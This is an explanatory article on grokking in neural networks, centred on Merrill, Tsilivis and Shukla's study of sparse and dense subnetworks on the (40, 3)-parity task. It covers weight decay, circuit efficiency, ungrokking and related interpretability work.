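# "A Tale of Two Circuits": Grokking as Competition Between Sparse and Dense Subnetworks

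## Grokking, the sparse parity task and the experiment

Grokking occurs when a neural network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) traces one instance of it to a competition between two parts of the same network. Early in training, a large group of neurons determines the network's answers, which are right on the training examples but no better than guesses on new ones. Later, the weights of a few neurons grow rapidly while those of the others shrink, and test accuracy jumps as these few neurons come to determine the answers. The paper calls the large group the dense subnetwork and the small group the sparse subnetwork, where a subnetwork is a subset of the neurons run with the rest removed. The three authors, all then at New York University, presented the work as a poster at ME-FoMo, the workshop on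 Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models at the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference.

### Late generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Grokking*, borrowing a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for deep understanding. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of tables such as division modulo 97. The network received each number only as a symbol, so it had to infer everything about 12 or 53 from the equations containing them. When trained on half the table, it reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about update 100,000 and came close to perfect only near update 1,000,000. Most practitioners would have stopped training long before then, since a network that has fitted its training data usually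 has little left to gain on new data.

Two more of their results are relevant to the parity experiment. Generalisation took longer with less training data. On a table of permutations, with a quarter to a third of the entries available for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. However, the million-update run used no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it.

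Merrill and colleagues use "memorisation phase" for the period when training accuracy is near 100% but test accuracy is still poor, and "grokking transition" for the later jump in test accuracy.

### The parity task

An (n, k)-parity task starts from a hidden set S of k positions out of n. Each input x is a string of n bits, every bit +1 or −1 at random, and its label is the product of the k bits in the hidden positions:

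π(x) = ∏ x_i, over all i in S.

Suppose n is 8 and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7. The input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1) has −1, −1 and +1 in those positions, so its label is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1. Flipping any one of those three bits flips the label, while flipping any of the other five leaves it unchanged. The task is sparse when k is much smaller than n. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb wired to a few switches out of many. The learner sees snapshots of the bulb and all the switches, and has to work out which switches matter.

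Computer scientists and cryptographers have long used parity as a standard hard learning problem. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) brought it into research on sudden improvements in neural networks and showed that parity produces grokking when the training set is small.

The task is hard to learn because a partly correct solution gets no partial credit. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the average error over some examples, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This works well when a half-right solution scores better than a wrong one. If the label is x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ is fixed at +1, the other two bits have four possible settings. Two give the label +1 and two give −1, so knowing x₁ doesn't help predict the label. If x₂ is fixed as well, the label equals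 x₃ or its negative, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Barak and colleagues state more generally that, over random inputs, the product of the bits in any set other than S has exactly zero correlation with the label. A guess that contains two of the three right positions therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess that contains none.

Theorists make this precise with "statistical query" learners, which receive noisy averages over the data instead of individual examples. Gradient descent with some noise is one such learner. These learners need on the order of n^k queries to find a sparse parity, which is hardly better than trying every subset, although about k log n examples are enough to identify it in principle.

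### The network and how it was trained

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A second weighted sum combines the neurons' outputs into a single number, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. In symbols,

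f(x) = u · ReLU(Wx + b),

where W holds the weights from bits to neurons, b the biases and u the output weights. Without the ReLU the whole expression would collapse into one weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and no such sum has the parity of two or more bits as its sign.

Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)·y), where y is the true label. If y is +1 and the network outputs −0.5, the loss is 1.5. An output of 0.3 has the right sign but still gives a loss of 0.7, and the loss reaches zero only once the output is at least 1. This matters for grokking because, as Leon (2026) points out in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, a network with 100% training accuracy can still have many examples inside the margin, where the loss is above zero, and these keep changing its weights.

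The weight norm measures the size of a set of weights as the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Weight decay adds a penalty on this norm to the loss, which shrinks weights toward zero unless fitting the data keeps them large. Merrill and colleagues write the penalty as λ times the norm, but the squared norm is more common. With the squared norm, each update first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1. The experiment's settings would then shrink each weight by 0.1% per update, and a weight that the data did nothing to sustain would halve in about 700 updates, or about 22 passes through the training set. The unsquared penalty pulls on the weights as a whole with the same force whether they are large or small, so the exact rate depends on which version the code used.

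The main experiment used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | (40, 3)-parity |
| Training set | 1,000 random examples |
| Test set | 100 examples, the same in every run |
| Hidden neurons | 1,000 |
| Loss | Hinge loss with weight decay, λ = 0.01 |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in batches of 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, constant |
| Runs | 5, each with its own training set and starting weights |

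Much of this setup comes from the earlier parity work. The small-sample runs in an appendix to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* use the same loss, learning rate and batch size on a network of 100 hidden neurons. Later work has also adopted the (40, 3) task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of three standard algorithmic examples of grokking, and Leon reuses nearly the whole configuration, running it for 300 passes through the data. When he tried newer optimisers such as Adam on modified networks, generalisation sometimes came even later or did not appear before training ended, so the result depends partly on the choice of plain SGD.

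The network is large for its task. W contains 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 weights, and b and u add 1,000 each, so the network has 42,000 adjustable numbers to fit 1,000 labels, more than enough to fit them by accident. In a random sample of 1,000, any given bit will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with the label, positive or negative, by chance. These correlations are as common among the 37 irrelevant bits as among the three relevant ones, and a thousand neurons can combine many of them into a function that gets every training example right but predicts new ones no better than guessing.

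### Whether the data identify the rule

Merrill and colleagues find it mysterious that a network that has already overfitted later learns the right rule "without any disambiguating evidence from the data". In one sense the data do lack such evidence, because no new examples arrive during training, and a memorising network and a parity network both have perfect accuracy on the existing ones.

The 1,000 examples are far more than enough to identify the three positions that determine the label. There are 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, so identifying the right choice takes log₂ 9,880 ≈ 13.3 bits of information. Fourteen yes-or-no answers would be enough if each halved the remaining candidates. A label provides nearly that much information, because a wrong subset agrees with it exactly half the time. After 14 random examples, fewer than one wrong subset on average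 still matches every label. After 30, the expected number is about 0.00001, and with 1,000 examples the chance that any wrong subset matches them all is negligible.

A learner can find the hidden set without knowing that k is 3. Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 40 unknowns that indicate whether each position belongs to the set. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can then find the set from little more than 40 examples. Neural networks evidently use a different method, since they can learn despite noise that would ruin ordinary elimination. An appendix to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports networks that learned sparse parities from a stream of examples with up to 49% of the labels flipped at random.

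The delay therefore comes from optimisation, not from missing information. At the start of training, the gradient on a neuron's weight from bit i depends on the average of y·x_i over the inputs that activate the neuron. Over all possible inputs, this average is zero. Over the activating inputs alone, it can be slightly different from zero, and in the cases Barak and colleagues analyse, it is larger for the relevant bits than for the irrelevant ones. For odd k, as here, this happens only because the neurons have biases. They calculate that, for a neuron whose starting weights are all equal, the difference between relevant and irrelevant bits shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). With n = 40 and k = 3, that is of order 1/40, while the sampling noise in an average over 1,000 examples is about 1/32. The comparison is rough, and the formula ignores constant factors, but it suggests that 1,000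 examples are barely enough for gradient descent, at least at the start, even though a search over subsets would need far fewer.

It also explains why the size of the training set matters even when the examples contain enough information to identify the rule. In the small-sample runs in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, large training sets produced no noticeable gap between training and test performance, very small ones never led to the rule, and grokking appeared only in between. Stronger weight decay let networks learn the rule from smaller training sets, until it became so strong that they could not fit the data at all. Edelman and colleagues studied the same relationship with roughly 200,000 training runs. Their networks needed many more updates near the smallest workable sample sizes, and wider networks could learn from less data. One thousand examples of a (40, 3)-parity is in the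 range where a network can learn the rule, but slowly.

### The curves to be explained

In the five runs of the main experiment, training accuracy reaches about 100% early on, while test accuracy stays around chance level (50%) for a long stretch of further training and then rises abruptly to 100%. The average loss shows the same pattern, so the jump is not merely an artifact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Merrill and colleagues report consistent results when they cut weight decay to 0.001, and when they use a hidden set of four bits instead of three, which raises the number of candidate subsets to 91,390.

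The test set has only 100 points, so a network that guesses will often score anywhere from 45 to 55, and a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Repeating the experiment does not reduce that uncertainty much, because every run uses the same 100 points. Still, a jump from 50 to 100 is far too large to be chance. There are also about a trillion possible 40-bit inputs, so the training and test sets almost certainly share none, and leakage is not a concern. The networks learned the rule, or something very close to it, well after they had fitted every training label. Merrill and colleagues looked for the cause in the individual neurons.

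## How a few neurons take over and what they compute

Merrill and colleagues prune the network to find which neurons determine its answers at a given moment, removing neurons until its predictions change. They rank the 1,000 hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights, the 40 numbers that connect a neuron to the input bits, and remove the lowest-ranked neurons first. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. The number of neurons in it is the network's effective sparsity, so a lower number means a sparser network.

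Suppose a network has four neurons, ordered from largest to smallest incoming weights. On one input, they add +0.9, +0.1, −0.5 and 0 to the output, for a total of +0.5, and the top neuron alone gives the same sign as the total. On a second input, they add +0.2, +0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, for a total of −0.1. The top one or two neurons give a positive output on this input, while the top three give a negative one, so the effective sparsity over both inputs is 3.

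The criterion is so strict that a single training example near the decision boundary can add neurons to the count, so the figure for a memorising network may overstate how many neurons matter for a typical prediction. The ranking also ignores outgoing weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the neuron up the ranking. Weight decay limits this problem because, for a given effect from a neuron, the penalty is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights are about equal in size.

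### The takeover

Effective sparsity can be calculated from the training examples alone, yet it falls by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumps. In the five main runs, it ends at six to eight neurons out of 1,000. Merrill and colleagues attribute the fall to weight decay, which has the most influence once the training loss is close to zero.

"A Tale of Two Circuits" then traces the neurons in the final active subnetwork back through training. It compares them with all the remaining neurons and with a random control group the same size as the subnetwork. The three groups have similar average norms until shortly before the grokking transition. Then the subnetwork's norm starts to rise rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons slowly fall.

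Plots of single neurons show the same change in more detail. The neurons that dominate when training accuracy first passes 98% grow slightly and then fade, and most of the thousand neurons end up near zero. The few that dominate at the end have about the same average norm as the other neurons during the memorisation phase, then grow rapidly. The paper calls them "inactive" in that phase, though "ordinary" might be a better description.

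Faithfulness is the share of the 100 test inputs on which a group of neurons, run alone, gives the same prediction as the full network. Because it measures agreement rather than correctness, a faithful group would reproduce the network's wrong predictions during memorisation as well as its right ones. With two possible labels, an unrelated group would agree about half the time. The sparse subnetwork becomes faithful at the grokking transition, and the remaining neurons become less faithful afterwards. Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups compete.

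Growing weights make a network sparser because the prediction depends on the sign of a sum, and the largest terms decide that sign. Suppose the contributions of six neurons add up to at least 1 in absolute value, and each of the other 994 neurons contributes at most 0.001. Even if all 994 contributions had the opposite sign, they would total at most 0.994, too little to change the prediction. Pruning could then remove all 994 neurons, even though none has a weight of exactly zero.

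Part of the pattern follows from how the authors chose the neurons. The final active subnetwork consists of the neurons with the largest incoming weights at the end of training, so their norm had to rise relative to the others at some point. By definition, they also reproduce the full network's final predictions on the inputs used to select them. The control group does little to address this, because the authors drew it at random rather than by weight size. Six neurons drawn at random from 1,000 would include one of the final six less than 4% of the time, so the control group's norm should track that of the remaining neurons.

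The selection does not explain why the growth is so abrupt, why it starts just before test accuracy jumps, or why so few neurons are enough. These features recur in the runs with weight decay of 0.001 and those with four hidden bits. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes a similar change in a network trained on a task from the physics of magnetism. As that network grokked, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, a substantial fraction of its neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero.

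### Whether norm growth causes the takeover

Merrill and colleagues think the rise in faithfulness is "likely a causal effect of norm growth", but they did not intervene on the norms to test this. The link is partly arithmetic, since a neuron with larger weights contributes more to the output. It is less clear whether norm growth explains the jump in test accuracy. The neurons may have to learn the three relevant bits before their norms grow, in which case the growth amplifies an existing solution.

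An experimenter could multiply the weights of the eventual sparse subnetwork by ten halfway through the memorisation phase to test whether it already encodes the rule. An immediate rise in test accuracy would show that it does. Capping the subnetwork's weight norm would show whether the transition to generalisation can happen without norm growth.

The closest later experiment changes weight decay instead. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, based one of their three tasks on the parity experiment, with 50 bits, 550 training examples, four hidden layers and the AdamW optimiser. They saved the network's state at many points between when it fit the training data and when it generalised. From each saved state they trained ten copies, changed weight decay differently in each for 500 epochs, and then restored the original setting.

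When made early in the memorisation phase, these changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, the network generalised earlier the more Lin and Wang raised weight decay, and later the more they lowered it. They also measured test loss along the straight line between the weights of each altered copy and those of the original run, taking each set of weights when its network first reached the same test accuracy. For late changes, the loss hardly rose along this line, which suggests that both runs were heading for much the same solution.

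This is good evidence that weight decay affects the timing, and it fits the idea that the network settles on a solution before its test accuracy moves. However, the changes applied to every weight at once, so they cannot isolate the growth of a few neurons. The parity results also come from 24 runs that Lin and Wang chose from 508 because they showed a long delay and a clean jump.

A different intervention separates generalisation from the small size of the final circuit. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong learning signal. They measured how concentrated the outgoing weight was with an effective neuron count, which equals the number of neurons if all have equal outgoing weights and falls to 1 if one neuron has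 all the weight.

Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser ended with an effective count of about 154 out of 256. The weights were almost evenly spread when the network first fitted its training data, and nearly all the concentration happened before test accuracy reached 95%, much as in the parity experiment. With equalised signals, the count was 254. The network still grokked and used the same kind of algorithm, but its test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

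A network can therefore grok modular addition without a small group of neurons taking over. Sager and colleagues found that the circuit also spread out on sparse parity, but their parity networks generalised without a delay, so those runs cannot show whether grokking on parity requires a takeover. The results suggest that the size of the final circuit depends on the training method as well as the task.

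### What the sparse subnetwork computes

The final active subnetworks in the five runs had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues noticed that these numbers match the sizes of two circuits that compute the parity of three bits. Both circuits are related to disjunctive normal form, a way of writing a logical rule as a list of the patterns that satisfy it.

The larger circuit uses one neuron for each of the eight patterns that three bits can form. For example, the neuron for (+1, −1, +1) can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2). The sum x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is 3 if all three bits match the pattern and at most 1 otherwise, so the neuron outputs 1 on its own pattern and 0 on every other. The output layer gives a weight of +1 to the four neurons whose patterns have a product of +1, and −1 to the other four. Exactly one neuron is active for any input, and its output weight is the label. This design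 needs 2^k neurons for k bits.

The smaller circuit keeps the four neurons for the patterns with label +1 but replaces the other four with two broader ones:

| Neuron | Computes | Positive when | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9) | x₃ = +1, and x₁ and x₂ are not both +1 | −1 |
| h₂ | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2) | the bits are (−1, −1, +1) | +10 |
| h₃ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) | the bits are (+1, +1, +1) | +10 |
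| h₄ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9) | x₃ = −1, and (x₁, x₂) is not (−1, +1) | −1 |
| h₅ | ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2) | the bits are (−1, +1, −1) | +10 |
| h₆ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2) | the bits are (+1, −1, −1) | +10 |

Together, h₁ and h₄ respond to all four patterns with label −1. Each also responds to one pattern with label +1, where a neuron with an output weight of +10 outweighs its contribution. On (−1, −1, +1), h₁ computes 1 + 1 + 10 − 9 = 3 and h₂ computes 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, while the other neurons output zero. The network's output is −3 + 10 = 7, and the positive sign is correct because the product of the bits is +1. On (−1, +1, +1), h₁ computes 1 − 1 + 10 − 9 = 1 and every other neuron outputs zero. The network's output is −1, which is correct because the product of the bits is −1.

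Four neurons are enough, as an anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out. The parity of three bits depends only on their sum, X, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The smallest circuit adds a constant of 1, from a neuron that ignores its input, to three terms that bend the output up and down as X increases:

| X | Constant | 2·ReLU(X − 1) | −ReLU(X + 1) | −ReLU(−X − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
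| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

None of the five networks ended with four active neurons, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that training does not appear to find a four-neuron solution. The pruning measure might miss such a solution, though. The constant neuron has a bias but no incoming weights, so a ranking that ignores biases would put it last, and the measured count could be far above four.

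Training can find the four-neuron solution under other conditions. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network on 1,200 30-bit strings, where the label depended on the first three bits, and displayed its weights. The network grokked and found the four-neuron solution. They penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, and report that the usual penalty on squared weights leaves redundant neurons on this task.

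That redundancy makes a subnetwork's size weaker evidence of which circuit it implements. A smaller circuit with some of its neurons duplicated could also have six or eight neurons. Other designs are possible too. For example, four pattern neurons with output weights of +2 and a constant neuron with a weight of −1 compute the same parity with five neurons in total.

Merrill and colleagues call their interpretation speculation and did not check it against the weights. Checking would be fairly easy because the two proposed circuits have different weight patterns. In the eight-neuron circuit, every neuron can have weights of equal size on the three relevant bits. In the six-neuron circuit as they wrote it, two neurons have a weight on one bit ten times as large as on the others. Four-bit parity would offer another test, since a circuit with one neuron per pattern would need 16 neurons, but they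 apply their size argument only to three bits.

Leon applied the same measure to 20 runs of each version of his network and also found small subnetworks. The version that generalised fastest ended with an average of about 7.4 active neurons, and a simpler version with just two added mechanisms ended with about 7.2. The average in the five original runs was 6.8.

Both of Leon's added mechanisms regulate how the network uses its neurons and connections, so this is not a straightforward replication. Homeostasis, as he calls it, raises the activation threshold of neurons that are active too often and lowers it for neurons that are active too rarely. Structural plasticity keeps only the 35% of connections with the largest weights and updates the selection every ten epochs. With both mechanisms, the network reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 19 and perfect test accuracy at epoch 22. Without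 any added mechanisms, it fitted the training data at epoch 70 and reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137.

An average of 7.2 could come from a mixture of sixes and eights, but also from many other mixtures. Another of Leon's versions reached perfect test accuracy with an average of about 24 active neurons, so a network can learn the rule without ending up at either of the two proposed sizes.

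### What the dense subnetwork has learned

Merrill and colleagues argue that a network before grokking is "not exactly memorizing". In the parity runs, the dense subnetwork does no better than chance on new inputs, as one would expect if it had only memorised the training set. Their evidence comes instead from the arithmetic tables that Power and colleagues introduced. Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and on division, with three runs of each.

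On addition, test accuracy rises above chance well before grokking and stays there. Its level matches the share of test equations that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in its training examples. If 12 + 53 is in the training set, for example, its answer also works for 53 + 12. When a random half of the table is used for training, swapping would work for about half of the test equations. In division the order matters, and test accuracy stays near zero until grokking. The authors hypothesize that the network learns early on that order does not matter in addition, and learns addition itself only later.

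The match between the two percentages is suggestive, but a more convincing test would check whether the model is correct on exactly those equations whose swapped versions were in the training set. The architecture may also contribute to the effect. A transformer combines its inputs through weighted sums and receives their order only through added position signals, so it may treat 12 + 53 and 53 + 12 alike from the start. The result comes from a transformer doing arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the dense subnetwork in the parity task has learned anything general.

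Later studies found other signs of early learning. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined ReLU networks that had memorised modular arithmetic examples, some with wrong labels. Their weights already roughly followed the periodic waves that solve the task. An idealised model extracted from those weights had high accuracy, even in settings where the original network never generalised.

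Chou and colleagues provide more direct evidence on parity. They analysed the hidden layer's representation of the inputs separately from the final weighted sum that turns it into a prediction. Across their algorithmic tasks, including parity, the representation improved gradually from early in training, while the final weighted sum adapted faster and became biased toward the training examples. The norm curves in the parity experiment might not show this progress, because a neuron's weights can shift toward the three relevant bits without growing overall.

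## Why the sparse subnetwork wins, and other explanations of grokking

Merrill and colleagues say weight decay makes the network sparser once the training loss is close to zero. When every example is outside the margin, the hinge loss is zero and only weight decay still changes the weights. It shrinks them until some examples fall back inside the margin, and the loss on those examples then counteracts the shrinking. Training is then in effect a search for the smallest weights that still fit the data. The paper does not derive why these weights should be concentrated in a few neurons, but the standard argument takes only a few lines of algebra.

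### What weight decay penalises

Take one hidden neuron with incoming weights w, counting its bias among them, and outgoing weight u. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing u by c leaves the network's function unchanged but turns the squared penalty on the neuron into

(u²/c² + c²‖w‖²) / 2,

which is smallest when its two terms are equal. Its value is then s = |u|·‖w‖, which can be called the neuron's strength. For example, a neuron with an incoming norm of 8 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 has a penalty of about 32. With both at 2, it computes the same thing for a penalty of 4.

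Weight decay pushes every neuron toward this balance, so the total penalty becomes the sum of the strengths. This is an L1 penalty, which uses absolute values instead of squares. If weight decay penalised squared strengths, a hundred neurons of strength 0.01 would add only 0.01 to the penalty in total, while a single neuron of strength 1 would add 1. Under the L1 penalty, both arrangements add 1. A neuron then keeps a nonzero strength only if each unit of its strength lowers the loss by as much as it raises the penalty, and other neurons shrink to zero. The unsquared norm in the paper's formula equals the square root of twice the total strength, so both penalties rank networks that fit the data equally well in the same order.

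The penalty depends on total strength and not on the number of neurons. Two identical neurons of strength ½ cost as much as one of strength 1. On three-bit parity, circuits of quite different sizes can also tie. Eight neurons such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), one for each pattern of the three bits, produce outputs of ±1 with outgoing weights of ±½. Each has strength 1, for a total of 8. If X is the sum of the three bits, the four neurons in

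−½ ReLU(X + 1) + 1½ ReLU(X − 1) + ½ ReLU(1 − X) − 1½ ReLU(−X − 1)

produce the same outputs, also for a total of 8. Combining half of each design gives six neurons and, again, a total of 8. Weight decay can therefore explain why hundreds of neurons fade, but not why the five networks ended with six or eight neurons instead of four. This agrees with the report by Pearce and colleagues that a penalty on squared weights leaves redundant neurons on a similar task.

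### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a more general version of the argument. They use "circuit" loosely for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large outputs with a smaller weight norm. Their explanation has three ingredients:

- The network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one.
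- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The memorising circuit therefore fits the data first. Once the generalising circuit exists, the network can lower its penalty without fitting the data any worse by shifting weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. Test accuracy rises during this shift.

Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a learned weight. With all three ingredients, test loss fell long after training loss. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, it fell without a delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks contain them.

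How completely the efficient circuit wins depends on how outputs grow with weights. Suppose that the generalising circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce an output of 1, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2, and the two together must produce an output of 4. The squared penalty for different splits is:

| Generalising output | Memorising output | Penalty if output grows with the square of the weights | Penalty if output grows in proportion to the weights |
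|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

In the quadratic case, each unit of output adds a fixed penalty, 1 from the generalising circuit and 4 from the memorising one, so the best choice is to use only the generalising circuit. In the proportional case, the first small amount of output from either circuit adds almost no penalty, so the best choice is a mixture, with 3.2 units from the generalising circuit and 0.8 from the memorising one.

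A theorem in the paper's appendix gives the same answers. If output grows with the κ-th power of the weights and the penalty is on squared weights, the less efficient circuit produces none of the output when κ is 2 or more. When κ is below 2, each circuit's share of the output is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the weight norm it needs to produce a given output. With κ = 1, norms of 1 and 2 give shares in the ratio 1 to ¼, or 3.2 to 0.8.

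The parity network belongs to the quadratic case because doubling all its weights and biases multiplies its output by four. The theorem therefore predicts that one circuit will end up producing all of the output, much as Merrill and colleagues observed. However, the theorem assumes that both circuits give identical outputs on the training data and that their norms add up, whereas a real network has many partly overlapping ways to memorise.

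### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues explain the difference in efficiency by the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every added example, which takes more weight. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so it needs no extra weight. Memorising should therefore take less weight than generalising when the training set is small and more when it is large, with a critical dataset size where the two are equal.

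They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. Networks trained on random labels could only memorise, and the norm they needed for a given output rose with the number of training examples. The norm did not rise for networks that relied almost entirely on the generalising circuit. Results for both kinds of network varied a lot between random initialisations.

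The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they generalised, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, because no new data had displaced the old. As predicted, the threshold barely moved when they changed the strength of weight decay, which penalises both circuits alike. The result held on most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

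Near the critical dataset size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise late and only partly. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the authors guess that some of the six would have done the same with more training. Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory because it was specifically predicted and appeared reliably.

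The critical dataset size is less definite than the theory implies. Networks ungrokked to about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training examples, but a network that started from random weights semi-grokked to the same level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and how training proceeds affect which circuits a network finds. They did not test sparse parity, so nobody has shown directly that the dense subnetwork is less efficient than the sparse one on that task.

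They also leave open why generalising circuits take longer to learn. On parity, this is partly because the relevant bits give a weak signal at first. To study the question, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded how long each took to generalise. To time memorisation alone, they trained the same models on random labels containing an equal amount of information.

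Small models generalised sooner than they could memorise, and showed no delay even when they were large enough to store the whole training set. As models grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did. Consistent grokking began near the size where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye extrapolated these trends to predict that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and at 197 and 199 no size they tried grokked in all ten runs. The two measurements are not fully separate, because a network may also memorise while it is learning to generalise. For the parity experiment, the result suggests that the network's large size contributes to the delay by making memorisation fast.

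### A few frequencies instead of a few neurons

The best-understood grokked network solves modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With modulus 113, the score for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms

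cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a few whole numbers k, the frequencies. If c is correct, every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer may score well at one frequency but rarely does so at all of them.

Nanda et al. divide training into three phases. During memorisation, the network fits the training examples. During circuit formation, the trigonometric algorithm grows while test accuracy is still poor. During cleanup, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution and test accuracy jumps, although much of the learning has already happened.

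In a run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail, the network reached perfect training accuracy by step 200. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct answers than the memorising one. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Their measure tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution, so that circuit may have overtaken the memorising one later than step 1,500.

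If parity training has the same phases, the few winning neurons would grow in the later phases, after they had started to pick out the relevant bits. The early improvement that Chou and colleagues found in the hidden layer suggests this, but Merrill and colleagues did not look for it.

The two cases also differ in what is sparse. Merrill and colleagues note that the addition network uses only a few of 56 possible frequencies, whereas the parity network uses only a few neurons. Many neurons can share a frequency, so an algorithm with few frequencies can still occupy nearly a whole layer, as in the networks that Sager and colleagues trained with equalised learning signals.

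### Separating norm, sparsity and structure

When a sparse subnetwork takes over, its norm, size and pattern of connections all change together. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tried to separate the effects of these changes. They built on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that would train well on their own. They trained a network until it had grokked, removed a fixed share of its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. In these "grokked tickets", training and test accuracy rose almost together. On modular addition, the method worked best with 70% of the weights removed and failed with 90% removed. It also shortened the delay before generalisation on sparse parity. Tickets taken before the original network had generalised did not generalise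 fully.

The ticket removed the delay in generalisation on modular addition, and two controls tested whether its starting norm or its sparsity alone could explain this. Full networks scaled down to the same starting norm generalised much later than the ticket. So did equally sparse networks pruned before training by standard methods, which were slower even than the full network. Neither property alone was enough to remove the delay.

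Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorised its training data and learned only which weights to delete, leaving the rest unchanged. Test accuracy was 68% at epoch 600 and 92% after 2,000 epochs. Ordinary training with weight decay was at only 53% at epoch 600 but reached 100% by epoch 1,400. The memorising network evidently contained most of a generalising one. But choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of learning, so the network did not generalise without training.

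These results support the claim by Merrill and colleagues that a particular subnetwork accounts for generalisation. On parity, Minegishi and colleagues also found that the set of largest weights changed fastest as test accuracy improved. The controls weaken the suggestion that sparsity itself helps the network generalise, since equally sparse networks with the wrong connections did worse. They provide less evidence about selective norm growth, which concerns particular neurons and not the total norm. The tickets are also far less sparse than the parity subnetworks, which keep fewer than 1% of the neurons.

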